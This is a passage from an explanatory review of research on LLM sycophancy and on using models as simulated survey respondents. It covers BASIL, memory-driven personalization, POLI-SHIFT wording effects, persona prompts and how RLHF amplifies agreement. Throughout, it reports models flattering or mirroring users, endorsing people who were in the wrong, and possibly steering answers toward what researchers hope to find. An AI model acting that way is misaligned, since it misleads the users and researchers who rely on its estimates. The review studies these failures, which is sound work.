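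Comparing the user's belief with the third party's isolates the effect of who holds the belief, because nothing else in the prompt changes. Comparing either with the no-belief prompt is less clean, because that prompt presents the evidence as known ("Suppose we know that the following happens"), while the other two present it only as someone's reason for a belief. A model might give the evidence less weight in those two prompts, which could explain why the third party's belief slightly lowered the Llama model's estimate.

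Even the better comparison requires judgment. *BASIL* notes that mentioning only one outside opinion may hint that the user shares it. If so, subtracting the third party's effect removes some real sycophancy. But a user may also know more than a stranger identified only by a first name, and a larger response to the user would then be partly reasonable. For example, a campaign worker who has spent months in a county may well know what people there think of a carbon tax, though the worker's own opinion of the tax is almost no evidence of theirs.

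*BASIL* also tests whether a shift makes the model's probabilities less consistent with one another. The model states its probability for X before the evidence, and how likely the evidence would be if X were true and if it were false. Bayes' rule then gives the answer that follows from these:

P(X | E) = P(E | X) · P(X) / [P(E | X) · P(X) + P(E | not X) · (1 − P(X))].

Suppose a model gives a deal a 50% chance, and estimates that both sides are willing to compromise in 60% of the cases that end in a deal and 20% of those that don't. Learning that both sides are willing should raise the probability of a deal to 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.10) = 75%. If the model's own answer given this information is 65%, and it rises to 75% after the user predicts a deal, deference has brought it to the right number by accident. If its own answer is 80% and rises to 90%, deference has made it worse.

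In the experiments, agreeing with the user increased models' error when they had already overreacted to the evidence, and usually reduced it when they had underreacted. Much of this is arithmetic, since raising an estimate that is already too high increases its error.

The researchers also fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest model in the table of results, on its own answers that were most consistent with Bayes' rule. The extra shift for the user fell from 1.16 to 0.12 in log odds, while the shift for a third party rose from about zero to 0.66. The model's answers still shifted with people's beliefs, but only slightly more when those beliefs were the user's.

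### Two weeks of real conversations

Real users usually reveal who they are gradually, over many conversations, rather than by opening with "As a conservative Republican", and many chatbots keep a record of those conversations. For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) recruited 38 students at American colleges to use the study's chatbot for two weeks in place of their usual one. The students made an average of 90 queries each, on topics from coursework to car repairs. The researchers then compared several models' responses with and without these histories.

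One part of the study tested personal advice. The models judged ten situations adapted from a Reddit forum in which readers had decided that the person asking was in the wrong. A response counted as sycophantic if it did not suggest any wrongdoing. With no history, 30% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's responses and 73% of GPT-4.1 Mini's were sycophantic. Adding a participant's full history raised the rate by 12 percentage points for Gemini and 4 for GPT-4.1 Mini. But conversations of the same length that contained nothing about the participant raised it by 9 points for Gemini and 5 for GPT-4.1 Mini. In these two models, most of the increase seems to come from the presence of a long conversation in the prompt, not from information about the user.

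A memory profile, a short summary of the user distilled from the conversations, had a much larger effect, raising the rate by 45 points for Gemini, 33 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 for GPT-4.1 Mini. The prompt with the profile also included an instruction to personalize the response, which may have caused part of the increase. GPT-5.1 showed no significant change with either the history or the profile.

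The other part is closer to the campaign worker's case. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 Mini explained one policy that the US government could adopt on each of ten topics, such as immigration or climate change. Each participant saw two explanations per topic, one written with the participant's history and one without, and rated on a four-point scale how closely each reflected their own political views. Batzner and colleagues had found that none of the studies they reviewed measured how people perceive supposedly sycophantic answers, and these ratings partly fill that gap.

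On average, the conversation history made no significant difference, but it did when it revealed the participant's politics. Both models also guessed participants' political views, and the participants rated the accuracy of those guesses. When a guess was rated "very accurate", the model's explanations were closer to the participant's views than when it made no guess, by about 0.4 points for Claude and 0.24 for GPT-4.1 Mini. Participants rated Claude's guesses at least somewhat accurate in 45% of cases and GPT-4.1 Mini's in 71%, although few of the conversations were about politics.

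These effects are smaller than those of an explicit label, and the evidence is weaker. Participants were not randomly assigned to reveal their politics, and those who did may differ in other ways. The same people also rated both the guesses and the explanations, so a generous rater could rate both highly, although the comparison with explanations written without the history reduces this problem. Still, a campaign worker whose chatbot has a memory can't assume that leaving their party and opinions out of the current prompt hides their politics from the chatbot.

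### Does mirroring survive when the prompt names a population?

Most of these experiments asked for something other than a population's beliefs.

| Study | What the model learned about the asker | What the model had to give |
|---|---|---|
| Törnberg and Schimmel | Party and ideology, or employer | Its own view |
| Fu and colleagues, no character | Political group, opinion or both | Its own opinion on a news item |
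| Fu and colleagues, with a character | The same | An opinion in character |
| *BASIL* | A belief about the answer | A probability |
| Jain and colleagues | Real conversations or a summary of them | Advice, or an explanation of a policy |

A model could easily mirror the asker when the question is "What is your view of a carbon tax?" but not when it is "What share of Republicans favor a carbon tax?" Only the second question has a correct answer, and a model might treat the first as an invitation to find common ground.

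The full crossed design described earlier, with a survey of the named population as the benchmark, would settle whether models mirror the asker when they speak for a population, but nobody appears to have published such an experiment. The claim that they do is therefore an inference from other tasks, and the case for it differs between emulation and estimation.

The best evidence on emulation is still the part of the study by Fu and colleagues in which models played a political character and the user moved their replies about as much as before. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) uses a related design on a larger scale. In it, 13 models play 275 characters, and a user states an opinion on a topic from one of 33 categories and asks the character to agree. The score measures whether the character agrees, not whether real people of that sort would, so a character who should share the user's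 opinion and one who is only being polite get the same score.

*The Illusion of Intervention* (2026) comes closer to a survey. It gives simulated respondents the age and sex of real participants in Pew polls and precedes each question with a statement favoring one answer. The statement resembles an asker's argument for a position, but the design does not vary who the asker is. A simulated respondent might follow the statement because it is persuasive, as a real one might, or because it changes what sort of person the model plays. The researchers also asked the simulated respondents for their party and ideology, which can help detect such a change.

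For estimation, the nearest evidence is one of the three tasks in *BASIL*. The model reads about a behavior and the country where it takes place, then gives the probability that people there consider it socially acceptable. In one version, the user first says they believe it is acceptable. The task therefore combines a named population with an asker whose belief is known, and the data include a correct answer for each country. But the answer is a verdict on a social norm, not a distribution of opinions. The main results also combine this task with moral judgments and forecasts of conversations, so they can't show how much of the shift in the model's answers came from the question about countries.

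*BASIL* does at least show that asking a model for a probability instead of a personal view doesn't remove the user's influence. Anthis and colleagues advise researchers to have the model predict as an expert instead of playing the respondent, partly to limit sycophancy. This advice is sensible for the reasons given earlier about emulation and estimation, but the *BASIL* result suggests it may not fully prevent sycophancy. Anthis and colleagues also warn that a model that understands what a researcher hopes to find could steer its answers toward that result.

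The user added an extra 2 points in the two commercial models. If that effect carried over to population estimates, mirroring would be a small problem there, since the best recent model is typically off by about 7 points on new poll questions. But those 2 points are averages over unrelated tasks, from two small models, and the user in the experiment expressed a mild belief in a single sentence. A worker who spends a long conversation arguing for a candidate's plan might have a larger effect.

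The effect probably also depends on what the asker reveals. "I oppose the tax" states the asker's own opinion, and a model that distinguishes the asker from the target population should not change its estimate for rural voters in response. "I think most rural voters oppose the tax" states a belief about the answer itself, which the model can agree with. *BASIL* tested explicit beliefs about the answer, so its results apply more to the second statement than to the first.

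Research on simulated respondents has paid little attention to how the asker's identity changes the answer. In a 2025 review of dozens of comparisons between models and human subjects, Anthis and colleagues reported that the papers did not explicitly discuss sycophancy. Many of those studies would have missed it anyway, because they used the same neutral researcher's prompt throughout. Their accuracy figures therefore apply to an asker with no stake in the answer, whereas a campaign asking about a plan it has just written usually has a stake.

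## How wording and context carry the asker's framing into the answer

An asker who states no opinion can still reveal one through word choice. For example, a campaign worker who asks what rural voters think of "the climate tax grab" shows opposition to the tax. Supporters and opponents of a policy tend to use different words for it, and a model's training text contains both sets of words.

A single word in a news story can hint at the politics of the outlet that published it. In *“Illegal,” “Undocumented,” or “Unauthorized”*, Merolla, Ramakrishnan and Haynes (2013) counted the terms that American news outlets used for immigration policy from 2007 to 2011. The word "amnesty" appeared in 56% of stories on legalizing immigrants in the *Washington Times*, a conservative newspaper, and in 28% of those in the *Washington Post*. Given equal numbers of these stories from each paper, two-thirds of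 those containing the word would come from the *Washington Times*. A model that has learned such patterns may continue a prompt that uses "amnesty" more conservatively, even without any training to please its users.

### Loaded terms and loaded premises

Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Framing the Narrative* with a test called POLI-SHIFT. They asked seven open-weight models and three closed ones about ten contentious topics, such as climate policy, abortion and the war in Ukraine. The questions concerned the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia, but some topics did not apply in all three countries, which left 23 combinations of topic and country. The models either chose an answer on a five-point scale or wrote up to 50 words, which three other language models scored on the same scale. High scores meant support for the "pro" side of an issue,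 generally the more liberal one.

The researchers varied three things separately:

- Contested terms: two versions of a question differed only in vocabulary. One asked about British military assistance to "the Ukrainian government" after "Russia's unprovoked invasion", the other about assistance to "the Kiev regime" after "Russia's special military operation".
- Loaded premises: two independently written items assumed opposite things. On immigration, one held that immigrants pay more in taxes than they receive in benefits, and the other that immigration lowers wages and takes Americans' jobs.
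- User biographies: a question from a national election survey followed a short description of the user's ideology, race, gender, age and education.

The table gives the gap between the average answers to opposing versions, in points on the five-point scale. For biographies, it compares a liberal user with a conservative one. Each range runs from the least to the most affected model.

| | Open-weight, multiple choice | Open-weight, free text | Closed, multiple choice | Closed, free text |
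|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contested terms | 0.51–1.55 | 0.27–0.92 | 0.16–1.01 | 0.25–0.36 |
| Loaded premises | 0.37–1.26 | 1.02–2.21 | 0.34–0.92 | 0.70–1.79 |
| User biographies | 0.83–1.48 | – | 0.61–0.68 | – |

Every model's answers shifted toward the side whose vocabulary the prompt used, in both formats. Changing only the terms moved the answer across the scale's midpoint in 16.9% of matched pairs for the open-weight models and 4.2% for the closed ones. A model could therefore oppose military aid when the user wrote "the Kiev regime" but support it when the user wrote "the Ukrainian government".

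Reversal rates depend heavily on the model and the format. Among the closed models, GPT-6 Luna reversed in 20.9% of multiple-choice pairs, while Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite reversed in at most 0.9%. The open-weight models reversed in 24.0% of multiple-choice pairs but only 9.8% of free-text pairs, though the free-text figure ranged from 7.8% to 20.5% depending on which model scored the replies. Some reversals are due to chance, since models sometimes contradict themselves when they get the same prompt twice, but chance can't explain the consistent direction of the shifts.

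The results also don't show that closed models are safer as a class, because all three closed models date from 2026, while most of the open-weight ones date from 2024 or 2025. Age doesn't fully explain the difference either, since DeepSeek V4 Flash, an open-weight model from 2026, had the largest terminology effect in multiple choice.

In the biographies, stated ideology mattered far more than race, gender, age or education. Six of the eight models with usable data shifted further from their answers to a politically neutral user when the user was described as liberal than when the user was described as conservative. Törnberg and Schimmel, by contrast, found that conservative users had the larger effect. The results may differ because the election-survey questions left the models more room to move left.

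### Why the premise results are harder to read

The premise effects are larger on average than the terminology effects (1.14 points against 0.74), but they are weaker evidence that the models changed their position. The terminology treatment words the same question in two ways, while the premise treatment has a model agree or disagree with two different claims, so its answers can differ even if its views are consistent.

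The scoring makes this clear. Let a be a model's agreement with the pro-side claim and b its agreement with the anti-side claim, each from 1 to 5. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues reversed the second score, so that disagreeing with an anti-side claim counts as a pro-side answer. The measured gap is then

a − (6 − b) = a + b − 6.

A model that agrees with one claim (4) and disagrees equally with the other (2) has a gap of 0. A model that agrees with both (4 and 4) has a gap of 2. Agreeing with both may be reasonable, since immigrants could pay more in taxes than they receive and also lower some workers' wages. A gap also appears if the evidence for one claim is stronger. For example, a model that strongly agrees with one claim (5) and mildly disagrees with the other (2) has a gap of 1.

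The open-weight models' average agreement was 4.29 with pro-side claims and 2.47 with anti-side claims, a gap of 0.76 (4.29 + 2.47 − 6). In 70.8% of topic-country combinations, they agreed with the pro-side claims and disagreed with the anti-side ones, as a model with settled liberal views would. In another 19.9%, they agreed with both, which accounted for 38% of the gap.

The free-text version has a different problem. It asks *how* immigration takes jobs from American workers, which assumes that it does. A model that explains how is answering the question as asked, but a judge will place its reply on the anti-immigration side. This matters to a user who reads only the reply, because the model has repeated the assumption without challenging it. But the reply doesn't show what the model would have said if asked *whether* immigration takes jobs.

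Contested terms don't isolate the effect of revealing the asker's views either, because the words also contain claims about the subject. "Unprovoked" is a claim about who started the war, and a reader who accepted it would have a reason to favor military aid. POLI-SHIFT also measures a model's own position. A model that opposes aid to "the Kiev regime" might still correctly report what share of British voters support that aid.

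### Messages that surround a simulated person

A language model asked to simulate a person is often given context, such as a conversation the person is taking part in. Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Revising Context, Shifting Simulated Stance*, tested how much that context affects the result. They had a language model read 1,821 Reddit conversations about three families of AI models and predict how one participant would feel afterward about the AI model under discussion, as negative (−1), neutral (0) or positive (+1). They then changed only the last message from another participant and had the model predict again.

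| Change to the last message | Average shift with GPT-5.2 | Relative to the starting average of 0.179 |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | −0.007 | −4.0% |
| Clearer explanation | +0.031 | +17.5% |
| New arguments | +0.080 | +44.8% |
| Replacement by a meme | +0.088 | +49.3% |

The percentages look large partly because the starting average was close to zero. The average would shift by 0.08 if 8 of every 100 participants moved up one step and the rest stayed put. When Qwen3.5-Plus made the predictions, however, new arguments and memes each moved the average by more than 0.2. The order of the four changes was much the same in 1,200 further conversations about nuclear energy, the keto diet, universal basic income and the SpaceX share offering.

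Paraphrasing the messages hardly changed the predictions on average. Three human annotators checked a sample of the revised messages and found that every paraphrase in it kept the original content. Shifts in opposite directions could cancel out in the average, but this result and POLI-SHIFT together suggest that rewording matters mainly when the new words favor a side.

The larger shifts are less clearly a fault. The researchers had instructed a model to write the new arguments and memes to persuade the participant, and in the prediction prompt they asked how the discussion might influence that person. A model that ignored a good argument would have disregarded its instructions. The researchers did not check the predictions with real participants, who might have moved as much, more, or not at all. Most of the memes' effect seems to have come from their text. When the researchers kept the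 text but replaced the picture with a white background, the rate of favorable changes fell only from 23.1% to 21.6%.

For a campaign, the risk comes from the background material included in the prompt. If a worker pastes in a two-page memo defending a carbon tax and then asks for a rural voter's reaction, the worker has simulated a voter who has just read the memo, which few real voters will have done.

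### Wording meant to make answers more honest

If wording can distort simulated answers, better wording might correct them. Survey researchers have long tried to reduce social desirability bias, people's tendency to give the answer they think others approve of. The researchers use neutral language, ask what other people would think, or promise not to judge the answers. Chapala, Mironov and Deng (2025), in *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling*, tried similar methods on simulated respondents.

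The researchers built 5,441 personas with the demographic make-up of an American election survey and asked each one ten questions, on topics such as refugees, gay marriage and health insurance. For nine of the questions, they labeled one answer, or one end of the scale, as socially desirable. They then measured how much further the simulated answers leaned that way than the real ones. For example, a value of 0.20 could mean that 70% of simulated respondents wanted more government help with health insurance, compared with 50% of real ones. On average, all three models leaned toward the desirable answers.

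The table shows how each change to the prompt affected the average absolute difference from the real answers. Negative numbers are improvements.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting difference | 0.314 | 0.178 | 0.198 |
| Neutral, third-person rewording | −0.065 | +0.043 | −0.050 |
| Third-person phrasing alone | −0.064 | +0.029 | −0.043 |
| Instruction to reason objectively | −0.051 | −0.018 | +0.042 |
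| Request for sincerity, with a promise not to judge | −0.043 | +0.020 | +0.065 |

Third-person phrasing was the most dependable change. It replaces "Do you favor" with a question about how "this respondent" would answer, and it helped two of the three models by more than the variation between questions would explain. The full rewording did so only for the smaller Llama model. Third-person phrasing may help because the model describes a person instead of speaking as one, which brings the task closer to estimation. But the gain is small, and for GPT-4.1-mini almost four fifths of the original difference remained.

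The promise not to judge made GPT-4.1-mini significantly worse, although survey researchers use such promises to put people at ease. Chapala and colleagues suggest that mentioning sincerity and judgment may have drawn attention to evaluation, but they did not test this explanation. They also reversed some of the questions, with poor results. One original question was about a man working while a woman keeps house, and its reversal was about a couple sharing both kinds of work, which is arguably a different subject.

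The socially desirable answer was also the more left-leaning one on all nine questions, so the third-person phrasing may have weakened the models' political default, their tendency to give approved answers, or both. The difference matters for populations where the approved answer is conservative, because a method that only moves answers to the right would make them worse.

### The format of the persona

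Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, reviewed 47 papers and found that researchers word persona prompts for the same person in quite different ways. The prompt may assign the role directly ("You are a Hispanic woman"), describe someone in the third person ("Think of a Hispanic woman"), or present an interview in which the respondent has already stated her ethnicity and gender. It may also leave out the ethnicity and gender labels and call her "Ms. Hernandez".

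Lutz and colleagues tested all combinations on five open-weight models. When the models wrote self-descriptions, names and the interview format reduced stereotyped vocabulary, such as "resilience" for Black personas and "heritage" for any persona who wasn't white. Explicit labels led some models to write some of the Hispanic personas' self-descriptions in Spanish, though the prompts were in English. This almost never happened with names.

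Less stereotyped writing did not always come with more accurate opinions. On 100 Pew survey questions, the best model, OLMo 2 7B, had an average Wasserstein distance of about 0.12 from the real answers when the interview format stated the person's race and gender. The distance was 0.14 when the interview used a name, and with most other prompts. The format made a modest difference, and the model was well ahead of random answers, which scored 0.25.

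The weakest models, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B, did poorly with every format. On average, their answers were further from the real answers than random answers were. In 88% of cases, the Llama model put more than 99.9% of its probability on one option. It often picked the option that most of the group had chosen, but it could not represent the minority, however the persona was introduced.

### When changing one fact changes the others

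Many simulations compare two prompts that differ in a single detail, such as a price or a slogan, and attribute any difference between the answers to that detail. Gui and Toubia (2025), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, argue that this inference can fail because the model also changes its assumptions about circumstances that the prompts don't mention.

Their example is consumer demand for 40 grocery and household products, each at eleven prices from zero to twice the regular price. They first had GPT-4o mini fill in details that the prompt left open. When the stated price was higher, the model also gave higher prices for the customer's last purchase and for a competing product, and a later expiration date. Such links are plausible in real shops, where an expensive bottle of juice often stands beside other expensive juice, but a price experiment is supposed to hold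 these details constant.

Next they asked the model whether a customer would buy each product at each price, and asked about 1,000 Americans the same questions. The Americans' purchases fell as the price rose, but the simulated customers' purchases first rose and then fell, even after the researchers excluded the price of zero, which is rare in real life.

A small invented example shows how unstated circumstances can hide an effect. Suppose a detergent costs either $5 or $7, and a rival brand costs $5 in half of all shops and $7 in the other half. These are the shares of customers who would buy the detergent:

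| | Rival costs $5 | Rival costs $7 |
|---|---|---|
| Detergent costs $5 | 50% | 80% |
| Detergent costs $7 | 20% | 50% |

An experiment sets the detergent's price at random, so the mix of shops is the same at each price. At $5, (50 + 80) / 2 = 65% of customers buy it, and at $7, (20 + 50) / 2 = 35% do. The higher price lowers the share who buy by 30 percentage points. Now suppose a model uses the correct numbers from the table but always sets the rival's price equal to the detergent's. It predicts 50% at both prices, so the price appears to have no effect.

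In symbols, let d be the stated price and u everything the prompt leaves out. An experiment measures

Σ P(buys | d, u) · P(u),

while the simulation gives

Σ P(buys | d, u) · P(u | d).

The two agree if u does not depend on d. In an experiment with real people, random assignment ensures this, because each person arrives with a purchase history that the researcher's price can't alter. A simulated customer has no history until the model supplies one, and by then the price is already in the prompt. This is the earlier problem of default details, except that the default now changes with the treatment.

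The same thing can happen in a message test. Suppose one prompt describes a carbon tax costing a household $200 a year and another describes one costing $800. The model may also treat the second tax as having a different sponsor, a more ambitious climate goal or a larger rebate. The difference between the simulated voters' answers would then reflect their reactions to those features as well as to the cost.

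### Two ways to repair the comparison

Adding the missing demographic details to the prompt improved the simulated demand curves but did not fully correct them. When Gui and Toubia also specified the competitor's price in a simulation about Coca-Cola, the simulated customers bought Coca-Cola if it cost no more than the competitor and refused it otherwise. Mentioning the competitor's price had made them decide on price alone, whereas real shoppers often don't check that price, and some prefer Coca-Cola anyway. In another test, as the researchers raised the number of personal characteristics in the prompt from 14 to 30, the error fell at first and then rose again.

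A statistician studying real shoppers can adjust for income after they have chosen, so the adjustment can't affect their choices. In a simulation, the income has to be in the prompt before the model chooses, and the model may give it far more weight than a shopper would.

Gui and Toubia prefer to tell the model about the experiment. They trace the problem to ambiguity in prompts such as "The product is priced at $7." The question could be what customers do in places where the price happens to be $7, or what they would do if someone set the price at $7 and changed nothing else. These questions have different correct answers, so no model can get both right from identical prompts. A model could still answer the intended question by learning that researchers usually mean the second one, but the demand curves suggest that GPT-4o mini had not learned this.

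Their revised prompt explains that a survey draws the price at random from a stated range and that each customer sees only one price. Across several OpenAI models, this reduced the error by between 1% and more than 60%. For GPT-4o mini, the average error in the purchase probability fell from 53 to 40 percentage points, which is still too large to be useful. Training that model on the real survey's answers for other kinds of product reduced the error much further, to 13 points, or 11 when the prompts described the experiment during both training and testing.

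Some of the gain may come from changing the model's role rather than from describing the experiment. The original prompt told the model that it was a customer, while the revised one told it that it was an expert in predicting customers' behavior, and models often do better when they don't answer in character. A prompt that gave the model the expert's role without mentioning the experiment would separate the two effects.

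Describing the design also tells the model what the researcher is testing. Researchers hide a study's purpose from human participants because people who know it may behave as they think the researcher wants. The revised prompt says that the customer is unaware of the design, but the model that produces the customer's answer has the description in its prompt. If the model infers that a researcher who varies the price hopes to find an effect, it may exaggerate one. A campaign can limit this risk by describing the comparison without saying which message it wrote or would like to win. It can't avoid the disclosure altogether, because the prompt would be ambiguous without the description.

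### How much of this is error?

Wording moves people too, so a model that responds to it isn't necessarily wrong. To find out, a researcher would give the same two wordings to random halves of a sample from the target population, give both to the model, and compare the shifts:

excess shift = (model's answer to A − model's answer to B) − (people's answer to A − people's answer to B).

Suppose 38% of rural voters favor a policy when a survey calls it "a fee on polluters" and 30% when it calls the same policy "a carbon tax", a shift of 8 points. If support among simulated voters is 50% and 25%, their shift is 25 points, an excess of 17. If it is 34% under both wordings, the model's answers are stable but the excess is −8, because real rural voters do respond to the wording.

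Models can react too little to changes in wording. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) changed a few letters or words in each of 30 short moral scenarios so that the meaning changed a lot. In one, a person who cuts off an elder's beard "to shame him" does it "to shave him" instead. People rated one version or the other on a scale from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). On the original scenarios, the ratings of all four models tested correlated with people's at 0.97 or higher. But between versions, people's average rating moved by 2.20 points, while GPT-4o mini's moved by only 0.42. Even Centaur, a model trained on some ten million human responses from psychology experiments, moved by only 1.25.

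These were older models, and some of the altered scenarios were bizarre, such as closing an elevator door on "an elderly mosquito". The experiment still shows why stability is the wrong goal. Models can shift too much when the same policy is described in the other side's words, as may be happening in POLI-SHIFT, and too little when a small change in wording changes the meaning. They can also shift by the wrong amount in the right direction. Hoq and Weninger (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments*, gave people and models the same survey experiment on how accurate information seems, and the models reproduced the direction of several effects but did not consistently match their size.

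POLI-SHIFT and the Reddit experiment include no human comparison, so we can't tell from them how much of the models' movement was excessive. Older human data allow a rough check for one pair of terms. In a survey experiment, Merolla and colleagues found that calling immigrants "illegal" or "undocumented" had little effect on Americans' views of immigration policy, while the description of the policy itself had a fairly strong effect. Immigration also showed the smallest terminology effect in POLI-SHIFT, 0.28 points, compared with 1.10 for the war in Gaza. The two studies were more than a decade apart and used different questions and scales, so the agreement may be a coincidence.

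Merolla and colleagues also found an exception among first- and second-generation immigrants, who reacted against the word "illegal" and became more supportive of legalization. A simulation that shifts every group's answers toward the asker's framing would get the direction of the effect wrong for the people most affected by the policy.

The human benchmark applies only to words that respondents would see. If a survey question contains the phrase "carbon tax", real voters react to it, and simulated voters should too. But if a campaign worker asks a model what share of rural voters favor "this job-killing tax", no voter has read that phrase, so any shift it causes in the estimate is an asker effect and is entirely error. A researcher can separate the two effects by quoting the survey question exactly in the prompt, then varying the text around the quotation to see whether the estimate changes.

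## Why training produces default views and agreement

One chatbot might give every asker the same distorted picture of rural voters, while another gives each asker a different one. These errors may arise at different stages of training. Researchers have looked for their causes in the text that models learn from, the ratings that shape their replies, the single assistant character that post-training produces, and the model's internal estimate of who is asking.

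### Text about a group and text by a group

Most writing on the internet doesn't state its author's age, race or home county. A rural voter complaining about fuel prices rarely begins with "as a rural voter". The label appears more often in text about rural voters, much of it written by outsiders. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, argue that a persona prompt therefore tends to elicit an outsider's idea of the group.

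Suppose rural voters write 30% of the passages that connect "rural voters" with a view of a carbon tax, and 60% of their passages oppose the tax. Outsiders write the other 70%, and 90% of theirs describe rural voters as opposed. A model that learns these passages perfectly will associate "rural voters" with 0.3 × 60 + 0.7 × 90 = 81% opposition, and more text with the same mix won't correct the figure.

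To test the argument, the researchers collected written answers from 3,200 people, covering 16 American groups defined by race, gender, age or disability. Some people answered for their own group, while others imitated a group they didn't belong to. Four chat models, including GPT-4, then answered as members of each group. The researchers compared the models' answers with both sets of human answers, using six measures of wording, meaning and position on a scale. For the groups with the clearest results, the table shows the number of comparisons in which a model's answers were significantly closer to the outsiders' imitations.

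| Group | "What is it like to be…?" (of 24) | Political opinions (of 48) |
|---|---|---|
| White people | 23 | 15 |
| People with impaired vision | 18 | 27 |
| Non-binary people | 16 | 32 |
| Generation Z | – | 27 |
| Women | – | 26 |

The six measures all use the same answers, so 27 of 48 is weaker evidence than 27 separate experiments would be. Still, the problem is clear in some of the replies. When GPT-4 answered a question about immigration as a person with impaired vision, it mentioned not being able to see pictures of crowds at the border.

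Names accompany people's own writing, so if missing author labels cause the problem, using names in prompts should reduce it. Prompts with a name like Darnell Pierre generally produced answers closer to what Black participants had written than prompts with the label "Black man" did. Names helped less for White men and women. In the multiple-choice test by Lutz and colleagues, names did not make the simulated opinions more accurate, so they may mostly improve how the answers read.

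Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson also found that the models' answers varied too little. In 100 answers, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 tended to cover only three of the five positions on a scale. The researchers blame the training objective, which they say rewards the more likely output. That explanation is doubtful for pre-training. If 60% of a group's passages oppose the tax and the model gives opposition a probability of q, its average penalty is

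−0.6 · ln q − 0.4 · ln(1 − q).

The penalty is lowest at q = 0.6, where it is 0.67, and rises to 1.85 at q = 0.99. Pre-training thus penalizes a model for treating a divided group as unanimous. All four models had further training as chat assistants, and the comparisons of base and post-trained models described earlier suggest that much of the uniformity comes from that later training.

Outsiders' writing can explain why a simulated group looks like a caricature. It can't explain why the caricature changes with the asker.

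### How a small preference for agreement grows

Preference training starts with comparisons. A rater sees two replies to the same prompt and picks the better one. The developer uses many such choices to train a reward model, a second model that scores replies. Its scores r are meant to predict the raters' choices, usually through the formula

P(raters prefer reply A to reply B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

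The developer then adjusts the language model so that its replies get higher scores, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. The whole procedure is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out what this does to agreement. In the ideal case, the trained model gives a reply y the probability

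P_new(y) = P_start(y) · e^(β · r(y)) / Z,

where β measures how hard the training pushes toward high scores and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose raters who see two otherwise equal replies have a 55% chance of choosing the one that agrees with the user. The agreeing reply then scores higher by ln(0.55 / 0.45) ≈ 0.20, and training multiplies the odds of agreement by e^(0.20β). The table shows how often the trained model agrees.

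| Agreement before training | β = 1 | β = 5 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55% | 73% | 88% |
| 1% | 1.2% | 2.7% | 7.0% |

Training turns raters' slight preference for agreement into a strong tendency to agree when the model could have either agreed or disagreed, but it has little to amplify when the model almost never agreed to begin with. By this reasoning, a model with firm information about rural voters' views on the carbon tax should be fairly safe from the effect, while one estimating support for a plan drafted last week should be more exposed.

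Real replies differ in more than agreement, so training generally increases agreement when agreeing replies score higher on average. Under strong optimization, even the average can be a poor guide, because a few agreeing replies with extremely high scores may outweigh the rest. In experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that score gaps favoring agreement were common and that behavior drifted in every configuration they tried.

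The same arithmetic could produce default views. If raters slightly favor a mildly liberal answer on climate policy regardless of who is asking, training can make the model give that answer nearly every time. If raters favor answers that match the user's beliefs, training produces mirroring instead.

### How much agreement comes from the raters?

Early evidence suggested that human raters were a source of sycophancy. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) found that people were more likely to prefer a reply that matched the user's stated or implied beliefs, all else equal. Some kinds of sycophancy also increased as the researchers optimized replies against the preference model (also called a reward model) behind Anthropic's Claude 2. That model had learned from both human and AI judgments, so its effect can't be attributed entirely to people.

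*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin et al., 2026), a newer study from Meta, finds a weaker preference. It examined three collections of human choices: HH-RLHF, from crowdworkers; Chatbot Arena, from visitors to a public website; and Community Alignment, from annotators in five countries. Each reply was scored on how far it supported what the user had said.

| | Preferred reply more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Preferred reply less agreeable |
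|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

When one reply was more agreeable than the other, it won about 59% of the time in the first two collections and 52% in the third. Much of this preference was harmless because the user was right. But when users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, agreeable replies had a win rate 23.4 percentage points above their loss rate in Chatbot Arena and slightly below it in Community Alignment. The choice of raters and their instructions evidently matter a good deal.

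Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that these figures weaken the claim that human feedback broadly teaches models to flatter. But the example with 55% shows why even a weak preference could be enough to teach flattery. A model rewarded for agreeing with users who are right may also learn to agree with users in general. The researchers did not train models on the three collections, so their figures can't show whether such training would teach flattery.

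The researchers trained a small Llama model with another language model as the judge, a common way to save on human labor. The judge followed a written rubric that either emphasized or suppressed one of 20 values, such as supportiveness. Under the rubric for social harmony, it had to reward replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". After 1,000 training steps, unwarranted agreement averaged 39.9% when the values were emphasized and 36.9% when they were suppressed. The gap had grown from 0.3 points at step 10, as the amplification account predicts. But the researchers had picked these values because they seemed likely to favor sycophancy, and 20 values picked at random had effects in both directions.

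The most direct challenge to the preference account comes from measuring the same models at every stage. Before preference training, developers usually fine-tune a base model on example conversations. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three small open models before and after each step. In the test closest to mirroring, users describe their background and beliefs, and the model chooses between two positions on a question about politics, philosophy or language research. These are the percentages of choices that matched the user's views:

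| Model | Base | After example conversations | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |

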